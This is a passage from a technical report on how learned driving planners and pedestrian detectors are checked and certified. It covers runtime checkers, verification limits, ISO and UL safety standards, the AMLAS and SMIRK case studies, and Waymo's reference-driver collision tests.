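A checker that rejects too many trajectories makes the car brake unnecessarily, which risks a collision from behind. Drivers already know unnecessary braking from production cars. How often it happens depends on how the system combines its sensors. Mobileye's chief executive said in a 2025 talk that braking whenever any one of three sensors triggers it triples the probability of unnecessary braking (summarised in Driving Vision News, *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*). For example, if each sensor gives one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the car brakes needlessly about three times in that period.

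Bansal and colleagues tested a strict and a less strict checker in the CARLA driving simulator. They imitated a planner that had missed an obstacle by recording the planner's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the planner alone collided in all ten runs, but adding either checker prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger, the planner alone completed every run, but the strict checker stopped the car in nine out of ten.

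The less strict checker used the lane boundaries that the learned model detected. It braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, only released the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignored the rest. With this version, the car completed seven of the ten runs past the harmless obstacle, still without a collision. This is encouraging, but the tests covered one type of scene, in clear weather with no other traffic.

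The improvement also depends on the learned model's lane detection. Bansal and colleagues allow the checker to use this output because the model's obstacle detection does not depend on it. They assume the lane boundaries are correct, arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. However, both outputs come from the same model and sensor data. If glare makes the model miss an obstacle and misplace the lane line beside it, the checker may release the accelerator when it should brake.

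Uber's one-second suppression of hard braking shows the danger at the other extreme, where the system delays every alarm until it is certain. This reduces needless braking, but in a short emergency it can use up all the time available to respond. A graded response, such as slowing slightly on weak evidence and braking hard on strong evidence, reduces the harm from false alarms while keeping more options open in a real emergency.

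### Emergencies in which no action passes

Both RSS and Simplex guarantee safety only from a safe starting point, and some emergencies begin outside it. With the values in the worked example and a 0.5 s response time, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs a gap of 111 m to a stationary lorry. If the lorry first comes into view at 100 m, the situation is already dangerous. If the car holds its speed for 0.5 s and then brakes at the required minimum of 5 m/s², it hits the lorry at about 7 m/s (25 km/h), even though it has responded properly. Braking at 7 m/s² after the same delay would stop the car in a total of 79 m, but a checker that enforced only the minimum would still approve braking at 5 m/s².

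Oncoming traffic is harder still. Under RSS, cars approaching each other in one lane should both brake, but the one in its correct lane may brake more gently. If both travel at 20 m/s, with the car in its correct lane braking at 3 m/s² and the other at 5 m/s², they need 138 m between them. When a car crosses the centre line 40 m ahead, there may be no action that satisfies the rule. RSS then requires an evasive manoeuvre only if a permissible one exists.

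When a collision is unavoidable, a checker that can only accept or reject would reject every proposal, including one that would make the collision much less severe. The checker therefore needs to be able to rank bad options, or the result can be worse than having no checker. Uber's design had this weakness because it ruled out hard braking when braking could reduce the severity of an impact but not prevent it.

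In this situation, one plausible design is for the system always to brake as hard as possible along its current path, which is easy to predict and test. Another is for it to carry out the learned planner's least harmful proposal, which might be a swerve through a gap that a simple fallback could not find. However, the second design relies on the planner's judgement when the checker is least able to confirm it, and a mistaken swerve can hit somebody who was never in danger. Hard braking is therefore the better default. A learned swerve is easier to justify if a separate sensor and detector can confirm that the new path is clear.

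### Proving that a network is safe

A checker would be less necessary if engineers could prove that the learned planner never makes a dangerous choice. They can attempt this with formal verification of the neural network. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property that the output must have. The verification tool then either proves the property for every input in the set, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. Unlike test drives, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

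Verification is difficult to apply to large networks. Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, an early verification tool, to prove properties of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 internal units, which amounts to roughly 13,000 parameters. Alpamayo 1.5 has ten billion parameters, about 750,000 times as many. Newer tools can handle larger networks, but Bansal and colleagues still judge such methods too computationally demanding for the large networks in current driving systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also reports severe problems with scale.

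They also report that it is hard to specify what to prove, a problem that faster computers would not solve. An engineer can use five numerical inputs to define exactly when the other aircraft is close and approaching, but nobody can define exactly which combinations of millions of pixel values show a child. Researchers therefore often prove only that small changes to one particular image cannot change the network's answer. This is useful because changing a single pixel can mislead some networks, as Bansal and colleagues note. But if a car takes ten images a second, proofs for 10,000 images cover about 17 minutes of driving, and they apply only to slight variations of those images. The proofs also do not show that the network's original answer was correct.

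Even a complete proof about one network would not show that the car is safe. Zheng and colleagues argue that a verified property provides practical assurance only if engineers connect it to what the whole system must do. They would focus formal proofs on parts whose correct behavior engineers can specify, such as the interfaces between components and the fallback controller.

### Detecting uncertainty and unfamiliar scenes

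The system can also estimate when the network is likely to be wrong. For example, developers can train several networks on the same task and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. A novelty detector instead measures how far an input lies from the training data. Either signal can trigger the fallback. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs, but these estimates don't guarantee safety. Networks trained on the same data may all learn the same mistake and agree on a wrong output.

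False alarms also limit how forcefully the car can respond. A detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar ones produces 360 false alarms an hour. Waiting for five flagged images in a row would remove many of these, but it would take about half a second. With the pedestrian 12 m ahead, the fallback has to act within about 0.6 s, so the wait would use most of that time.

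Some methods, such as conformal prediction, do provide a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction uses separate test data to calculate an error margin that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Zheng and colleagues suggest including such margins in the data that perception passes to the planner, so that a pedestrian's position would come with a range. At a probability of 99 per cent, though, the true value falls outside the range for one estimate in a hundred, or once every ten seconds on average at ten estimates a second. The basic guarantee also depends on the road resembling the test data, so it is weakest in an unfamiliar scene.

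Unfamiliar objects are not always dangerous, either. A parade float is unusual but may be easy to avoid, while a child stepping out from behind a parked car is a common hazard that a novelty detector may not flag. Novelty detection is therefore more useful for decisions that allow several seconds, such as slowing down in unusual fog or leaving the motorway when the lane markings look strange. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when it cannot meet its requirements, which can prompt the planner to slow down before there is an emergency.

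The condition that triggers the alarm may also weaken the fallback. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* describes a car that moves from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch, where a model specialised in dry roads may no longer match how the wheels move. The system may then switch to a model validated for low grip, and its monitor may request a fallback while it is unclear which model applies. The paper presents this scheme as a hypothesis. Even if it works, braking takes much longer on a slippery road, so the detector has to react early enough to allow for that.

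### How developers describe their checks

Waymo gives the most specific public description of a check on a learned planner. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims that a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories its generative model produces. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop".

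However, Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A classic Simplex checker, by contrast, is simple enough to verify. A learned checker may recognise dangers that a formula would miss, but engineers then have to justify a second learned component. Waymo states in its 2025 post that the model that generates the trajectories produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the checker relies on those signals, an error in the model could affect both the plan and its check. Waymo calls the layer independent, but does not explain in either post which sensors and software the layer shares with the planner.

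Nvidia describes a design closer to Simplex. The company claims that its DRIVE AV software pairs a safety-certified perception and planning system with an end-to-end system that runs Alpamayo. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this software, and Nvidia calls the system alongside the end-to-end one in that car a "classical safety stack", which provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that chief executive Jensen Huang also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. The name suggests that it helps choose between the two systems. If so, its errors matter as much as those of either planner, because it could reject a good trajectory or let a bad one through.

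Mobileye, where RSS originated, divides the driving task among several models. Its *Physical AI* describes separate components for sensing, planning and acting. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that the company's driverless system runs independent sensing systems in parallel, which continuously validate one another. Mobileye calls its method of combining redundant parts Primary-Guardian-Fallback. As Driving Vision News summarises it, the company claims that at least two subsystems must fail before the whole system does. This holds if the guardian switches from the primary output to the fallback when it should, and if no single cause disables two subsystems. Mobileye's web page *AV Safety* reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD certified its safety approach for Level 4 in May 2026. The certification is an outside assessment of the approach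 and does not measure how often the system misses hazards.

Mobileye is also developing a slower layer for understanding context. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) describes this layer as separate from fast, safety-critical decisions. Waymo similarly separates the two and says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control. Both companies therefore avoid relying on slow reasoning in the last second before a collision.

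Wayve, a British developer, favours a single large network that turns sensor data into motion. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that more data alone would not remove the network's hallucinations, and argued for an architecture that remains end-to-end but is also functionally safe. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, calls the result a "safety-by-design architecture". These statements express a goal but do not identify a component that can overrule the network.

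Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla's system as camera-only and end-to-end. This leaves open whether other software can override the network's output, since an end-to-end planner can run alongside a separate checker. In the same article, a Waymo vice president says that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because strict standards would favour the company with the longest record of driverless operation.

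An assessor comparing these systems would need to know how often each checker rejects a safe trajectory or passes a dangerous one, which inputs it shares with the planner, and what the car does after a rejection. None of these statements includes either error rate. The names of the architectures are an unreliable guide, since a "separate" layer may use the same camera data as the planner, and an "end-to-end" car may have a simple emergency brake that works without the network.

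## Applying safety standards to a learned component

Checks and fallbacks limit the harm that a learned component can do, but the developer still has to show that the component is safe enough for its task. Several standards describe how to make that argument. One example of such a component is a pedestrian detector, a neural network that finds people in camera images and can trigger emergency braking. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells the full texts of the standards that apply to this detector, but only the introduction, scope and list of clauses are free to preview. Outsiders learn the details largely from researchers who have applied the standards and published the results.

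### ISO 26262: rating the hazard

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers harm caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. In the detector, a malfunction might be a memory error that deletes a pedestrian from the output or a programming mistake that delays the braking signal.

The developer lists the hazards and rates each one for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm. E4 applies if such situations make up more than 10 per cent of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99 per cent of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, and at C3, fewer than 90 per cent could.

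The ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which governs how rigorously engineers must develop and test the parts involved. S3, E4 and C3 give ASIL D, the strictest level. Each one-step reduction in a rating lowers the level by one, from D through C and B to A. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The ratings in the table are examples for a car that often drives in town.

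| Malfunction | Vehicle | Ratings | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a pedestrian | Car with a driver who can usually brake in time | S3, E4, C1 | ASIL B |
| Detector misses a pedestrian | Driverless taxi | S3, E4, C3 | ASIL D |
| Detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and the car brakes hard | Either | S2, E4, C3 | ASIL C |

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) assessed missed pedestrians and needless braking in SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that assists a driver in a simulator. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can brake, and needless braking as somewhat less severe but almost uncontrollable. Needless braking can therefore require more rigour than a missed pedestrian when a driver is on board, but without a driver, the missed pedestrian becomes at least as serious.

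The C1 rating holds only if the driver has enough time to react. If a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, an average supervising driver responds too late, so the hazard should be rated C3 even with somebody at the wheel.

This stage produces a hazard analysis and a safety goal for each hazard, for example that the car must not brake hard without cause. Every requirement that engineers derive from a goal inherits its integrity level. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) states that AI-based systems struggle to demonstrate compliance at levels such as ASIL D for automated driving perception. ISO 26262 does allow developers to divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. A runtime monitor could then carry ASIL D while the network needs only quality management, but any shared cause of failure undermines the division.

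### Why its software methods fit trained networks badly

ISO 26262 controls software faults mainly by prescribing how people write and check the code, rather than by setting a maximum error rate. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage. Many of these assume a complete specification and an implementation that people can read, and a trained network usually has neither.

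A pedestrian detector lacks a specification because nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like in an image. A training set is a poor substitute because it contains a limited number of cases, whereas a specification covers all of them. Salay and Czarnecki point out that reviewers could still recognise faulty logic in a detector without a specification, since everyone is an expert on what people look like. But reviewers cannot see a learned detector's logic by reading its millions of parameters, as they could by reading a braking rule.

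Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many methods remain usable, giving double weight to those that ISO highly recommends. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. If there is a specification but the implementation is unreadable, nearly all the testing methods remain, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods apply.

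Some methods still apply but reveal little. Code coverage, for instance, measures how much of a program's code runs during testing. A typical network performs the same calculations on every image, so testing it on a single photograph of an empty road can run almost all of its code without showing whether the network recognises a child.

The standard is still useful for everything around the network, including the processor, the memory and the software that sends the braking command. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, divides the work this way and uses ISO/PAS 8800 for the model and the AI system that contains it.

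### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

A detector can fail to recognise a pedestrian even when the hardware and software work as designed, as happened in Tempe. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a complement to ISO 26262, covers this kind of hazard under the heading "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

The standard distinguishes two kinds of weakness. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the designers' requirements, such as Uber's failure to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera's short range in the dark. Either kind causes harm only when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, a car is on a motorway when its emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. For the pedestrian detector, triggering conditions might include low sun, an umbrella that hides a face, or a parked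 car that covers a child up to the shoulders.

Developers try to find these conditions and test the system's response to them, then look for hazardous situations nobody has thought of yet. The resulting documents include a list of weaknesses and triggering conditions, a test strategy, the results, and a recommendation on whether to release the system. After release, the developer must keep watching for new problems.

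Before testing, the developer also has to set an acceptance criterion, which defines a reasonable level of risk, and a validation target, which is the test result that would show the criterion is met. In ISO's examples, the criterion is one accident per "X km" and the target is a test run of "Y" hours without hazardous behaviour, but the developer has to supply X and Y.

If the remaining risk is too high, ISO's listed measures include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing authority to someone else. A handover comes too late to protect a pedestrian 12 m ahead, so the developer has to improve the detector or restrict where and how fast the car drives.

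*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. The introduction to ISO 21448 does name machine learning and place the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within the standard's scope, but the standard lacks detailed guidance on training data and models.

### ISO/PAS 8800: from training data to monitoring in use

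ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) supplies much of the guidance on applying safety standards to learned components. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO issues to meet an urgent need, often ahead of a full standard. The vehicle's designers still do the hazard analysis, and they pass safety requirements down to the team that develops the AI.

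That team follows a lifecycle from requirements through design, data, testing and safety analysis to monitoring on the road. It works with safety-related properties of the model, such as robustness, meaning that rain or a slightly different camera angle should not change the result. At each stage, it adds evidence to an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI system.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which Hawkins (2025) wrote for BSI, applies the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle to a network that detects stop signs. The example covers a single pass through the main development stages and leaves out monitoring after release.

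| Stage | What the stop-sign example requires or does | Resulting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Detect a sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 m; place it within 1.2 m of its true position | Definition of possible inputs, AI safety requirements, known weaknesses |
| Design | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness | Description of the architecture and development process |
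| Data | Use realistic, accurately labelled images of UK road signs in every relevant combination of conditions | Data requirements, safety analysis of the data |
| Verification | Test on separate images, with extra cases that are hard for human drivers | Verification report |

Mean average precision is a single score that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates them. This makes models easy to compare, but it could hide a serious weakness in one of the three. Hawkins therefore requires developers to justify the claim that a score of 0.90 satisfies all the original safety requirements.

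At the data stage, data requirements partly take the place of a specification. The images in Hawkins' example came from Germany, so the developers had to remove signs that UK roads do not use. There were too few images with heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. For a pedestrian detector, the requirements might cover children, wheelchair users and people carrying large objects, each at several distances and partly hidden. If nobody thinks to include wheelchair users, the network may fail to recognise them, and a test set with the same gap will not reveal the failure. This is why the people who assemble the verification data in Hawkins' example take no part in developing the model.

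A requirement for detecting stop signs cannot be applied unchanged to pedestrians, because the system has much less time to detect a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, a car takes 5.8 s to cover 80 m, so at ten images a second the system has about 58 images in which to detect the sign. If a pedestrian is 12 m ahead, a little under half a second remains after the vehicle's own delays, enough for about four images.

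Suppose the pedestrian detector succeeds in 95 per cent of images and its errors are independent. If one detection in four images is enough to trigger braking, the system misses about six pedestrians in a million. But Hawkins' example allows false detections in up to 1 per cent of images, which at ten images a second would mean a false alarm every ten seconds. If the system instead waits for three detections in four images, false alarms fall to a few a day, but it misses one pedestrian in 71. Errors are not independent, however, since a dark coat against a dark background is likely to cause several misses in a row. Developers therefore need a requirement for sequences of images as well as one for single images.

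ISO/PAS 8800 calls for field data and periodic reviews of the assurance argument after the system is released. A developer that retrains the network must also validate and approve the new version before deploying it, because retraining changes parameters throughout the network. For example, a detector retrained to recognise people with umbrellas may miss some cyclists it used to detect.

### Classes of AI and levels of use

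ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), comes closest to a rule on which functions AI may perform. The report, which applies to all industries, classifies AI technology by how well existing safety standards can cover it, and separately classifies uses of the technology by their effect on safety.

| Class of technology | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Class I | Existing functional safety standards are sufficient |
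| Class II | Existing standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that make up the difference |
| Class III | No suitable set of methods is known |

| Level of use | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | AI is part of a safety function and can make its decisions automatically (A1) or cannot (A2) |
| B | Engineers use AI only to develop the safety function |
| C | AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
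| D | AI cannot affect the safety function |

A pedestrian detector that can trigger braking belongs to level A1. Nobody can fully specify or inspect it, so it does not fit Class I, but it belongs to Class II if the developer can identify methods that compensate, such as data requirements, separate testing and a runtime monitor. A very large model that plans the whole manoeuvre may be closer to Class III if nobody can say what evidence would be sufficient.

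ISO/IEC also gives a qualitative overview of the risk associated with each combination of class and level. A Class III technology at level A1 is the hardest to defend, since by definition no known methods can demonstrate that it is safe enough. This amounts to strong advice against that combination, although a technical report sets no binding requirements. A model can also move from Class III to Class II without being modified if researchers find a reliable way to verify large networks.

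A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn the guidance into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. According to BSI, the series keeps the scope of the original document, which covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI errors, and AI as a development tool. The published scope does not exclude emergency decisions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

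### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083: the whole vehicle

A vehicle with a good detector can still be unsafe, so two other documents address the vehicle as a whole. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* reports that the standard explicitly mentions problems of neural networks, such as their vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which are altered to deceive them. The standard also requires rigorous justification of safety claims. The developer of the pedestrian detector, for example, would have to explain why the tests the network passed represent the streets where the car will drive.

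ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) describes a draft that focused on Levels 3 and 4 and started from safety goals for the whole vehicle. ISO published the final document in 2025. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, according to that specification's introduction. Together, the two documents connect the detector's miss rate to the car's behaviour, which also depends on its speed, brakes and other sensors.

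### AMLAS: a worked safety case for a pedestrian detector

Standards describe what a safety case should contain but leave much of the argument to the developer. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides templates for it. The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages:

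1. Define the component's role in the system and the scope of the safety claim.
2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Specify and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data that did not influence the training.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

Each stage has its own argument pattern, a diagram that links a claim to the evidence for it. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim holds only for a particular system, role and environment. The same detector could be safe enough to assist a driver on country roads but unsafe for a driverless taxi outside a school.

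SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, shows how much work it takes to apply safety standards to a learned component. Borg and colleagues limited it to a rural road in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. The radar first looks for an object that the car would hit within 4 s. The network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If the network finds a pedestrian and the detector accepts the image, the car brakes as hard as it can. Even this small system needed 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. It exists only in simulation, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

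On the safety case's verification images, the network alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector reduced them from 330 to 23 for objects within 80 m, which met the requirement. But it raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, out of about 152,000. Some of these people may have looked unfamiliar to the detector, because the verification images included a child and the training data contained only adults. In this design, the anomaly detector makes the car less likely to brake, unlike a checker that brakes when it rejects a plan.

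The higher number of misses was still within the requirement, which allowed the network to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 m. With the anomaly detector, it missed about 3 per cent. Under a stricter requirement for image sequences, the system was supposed to miss a pedestrian no more than once in 99 per cent of sequences of five images. On the verification data, 2.3 per cent of sequences contained more than one miss. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because their results use a limit of 3 per cent, but the written requirement allows only 1 per cent. An assessor can find such a discrepancy only if the developer discloses both the requirement and the result.

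Averages can also hide failures in the most dangerous cases. On a different test set, SMIRK detected 99.8 per cent of pedestrians overall but only 76 per cent of those who were partly hidden. Images of partly hidden pedestrians made up 778 of almost 140,000 but accounted for 185 of the 212 misses. A child stepping out from behind a parked car, as in Santa Monica, is partly hidden when the system has to react.

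*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing on the time before release. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS for supervised learning, in which people label the correct answers in advance, and do not primarily address generative models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to models that learn from rewards.

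### No standard reserves an emergency decision for people

The safety standards' published scopes, introductions and lists of clauses do not forbid a learned component from making any particular emergency decision, and the researchers' accounts report no such ban.

| Document | What the developer produces | Limits on what AI may decide |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazard analysis, safety goals, safety case | None; greater risk demands more rigour |
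| ISO 21448 | Acceptance criteria, triggering conditions, release recommendation | None; the scope specifically includes emergency intervention systems |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Assurance argument for the AI system | None; not restricted to particular AI methods or vehicle functions |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Class of technology and level of use | Advice only |
| UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 | Safety argument for the whole vehicle | None reported |
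| AMLAS | Safety case for the learned component | None |

A general ban on learned emergency braking would contradict the scope of both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, though a clause in one of the paid texts could still restrict a specific design.

The burden of proof limits what a developer can delegate. Under ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins explains, the AI team must tell the vehicle's designers about any inputs for which the component does not meet its requirements. If a detector finds only 76 per cent of partly hidden pedestrians, the designers can add a sensor without this weakness, slow the car near parked vehicles or keep it out of such streets. If these measures do not reduce the risk enough, the developer has no convincing safety case for driverless operation there. The developer may then rely on the learned component to brake for pedestrians on an open road, but not in a narrow street full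 of parked cars.

More ambitious uses of a learned component require more evidence of safety. Before letting one swerve around a pedestrian, engineers need evidence that it can detect the pedestrian, find a free path and leave other road users enough room. A purely end-to-end system may have no separate detector whose miss rate they can test, so they need more evidence from the behaviour of the complete vehicle.

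Language models add further problems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models in vehicles, particularly on latency and value alignment (whether a model pursues the goals people intend). It also argues that safety engineers will have to work differently with the companies that supply the models. A carmaker that buys a model may not know what data the supplier trained it on, which would make even the basic data requirements hard to meet.

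The same burden applies to decisions the developer leaves to a person. ISO includes remote assistance in the scope of ISO 21448 and treats a driver who falls asleep while supervising a Level 2 system as foreseeable misuse. A developer that makes the driver or a remote agent responsible for emergency braking would therefore have to show that this person can respond in time, which for many emergencies is harder than showing that a network can.

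### Whether standards should set a performance threshold

Critics often say these standards regulate the process without specifying how well the result must perform. Two companies could follow the same lifecycle and release detectors with very different miss rates. ISO acknowledges that ISO/PAS 8800 has no detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many applications and changes too quickly.

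Without an official number, developers may borrow one. Borg and colleagues took their requirement of 93 per cent accuracy from an example in the AMLAS guidance, but then checked whether it suited SMIRK. Hawkins describes how developers can derive a requirement of 95 per cent per image from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. He does not give the permissible number, so readers cannot check the derivation.

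Defenders of this approach reply that the right threshold depends on the use. A simple calculation supports them. If every undetected pedestrian in the car's path is hit unless somebody else prevents it, the highest acceptable miss probability is:

p_max = r / (n · u)

Here r is the tolerated number of collisions per kilometre, n is the number of encounters per kilometre in which the car must brake to avoid a pedestrian, and u is the share of these encounters in which nobody else would prevent a collision. Suppose society tolerates one such collision in 100 million km and such an encounter occurs once every 10,000 km. In a driverless car, u is 1, so the system may miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If a driver would prevent nine out of ten collisions, u is 0.1 and the system may miss one in 1,000. If the driverless car halves the number of encounters by slowing down near parked vehicles, its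 system may miss one in 5,000.

These probabilities apply to whole encounters, not single images, so they also depend on the camera's frame rate and the time available. Requiring the same accuracy of every detector would be too strict for some vehicles and too lax for others.

The reply is persuasive about the detector, but it leaves open who chooses r. Engineers can estimate how often pedestrians step out and how often drivers brake in time, but they cannot calculate how many deaths are acceptable. ISO defines unreasonable risk in terms of "valid societal moral concepts", which a manufacturer has no special authority to determine. A regulator could set the tolerated collision rate for the whole vehicle and let each developer derive its own requirements for the detector. The safety case would then have to show every step of that derivation, so that an assessor could challenge a number such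 as 95 per cent before the car is on the road.

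## Gathering evidence that a learned response is good enough

A figure such as 95 per cent in a safety case has to come from tests, and somebody has to decide beforehand what result would be good enough. Developers and regulators mostly compare the system with a human driver rather than require it to avoid every collision, because some emergencies leave no time for any driver or machine to do so. How strict this standard is depends on which human they choose, since an attentive driver avoids collisions that a tired or drunk one does not.

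### Two model drivers

A reference driver model is a mathematical model of a competent human driver. Engineers put the model and the ADS into the same simulated emergency and compare the outcomes. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes such a model to distinguish collisions that a competent and careful driver could prevent from those that such a driver could not. If another car cuts in, the model driver begins a fixed sequence of steps when that car has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.

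| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Building up to full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) |

The brakes therefore begin to work after 1.15 s. At 108 km/h, with the stationary lorry 100 m ahead, this driver needs 103 m to stop and hits the lorry at about 23 km/h. When the pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the car is still moving at 28 km/h on impact. The model was meant for motorways without pedestrians, so the second case is only an illustration. But an ADS could match this driver and still hit the pedestrian at almost its original speed, whereas onboard software with a total delay of half a second would stop the car in time.

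Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), is never drunk or drowsy and is already looking at the danger when it arises. Waymo points out that real drivers are not always in that state and that nobody knows how many miles they drive in it. The company therefore uses NIEON in simulated emergencies and a different benchmark for crash rates.

NIEON's response time varies with the situation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a straight line fitted to data from drivers who had their eyes on the road:

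response time = c + m × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is how long the conflict takes to develop, and c and m are constants. The model driver responds sooner to a child who darts out than to a car that drifts slowly across a lane. Reducing c makes the driver respond sooner in every scenario, much like choosing a better percentile of the human population, so Waymo can adjust how hard the test is. According to the paper, Waymo sets c so that passing the test supports the claim that no unreasonable risk remains. This again leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is reasonable.

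### Waymo's simulated emergencies

In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo runs the ADS and NIEON through groups of similar scenarios and compares how many collisions each has and how many of those would cause injury. The tests cover only conflicts that another road user creates. The method goes back to at least 2020, when *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* described a simulated agent whose reaction time, steering and braking came from recordings of ordinary drivers.

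Waymo has also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, on the kinds of road where its cars drove. It then simulated the ADS in place of the drivers. Waymo reports that the ADS avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The 82 per cent is the relevant result for emergency responses. The perfect score is not evidence about them, because a car that stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit does not start those conflicts and so never reaches the emergency. In a later comparison on a smaller set of the responder cases, Waymo's researchers reported that the ADS avoided 75 per cent of the collisions and NIEON 62.5 per cent. This lead over an attentive driver is modest and comes from a handful of crashes.

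Reconstructing human crashes also leaves out the crashes that only an ADS would have, such as those that happen when the car brakes hard for a shadow or stops in a live lane because it cannot interpret the road.

Waymo built the ADS, the model driver and the simulator, and reported the results itself. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the company's software. The evidence would be more convincing if an independent body chose the scenarios, kept them secret until the test and set c. Existing independent studies use crash records from the road, which measure something different.

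### Testing the claim about Santa Monica

After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo said that its car hit the girl at under 6 mph and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. It called the model "peer-reviewed" in the statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Peer review of the model does not mean that reviewers checked this calculation, and the quoted statement does not include when the girl became visible or the modelled driver's response time.

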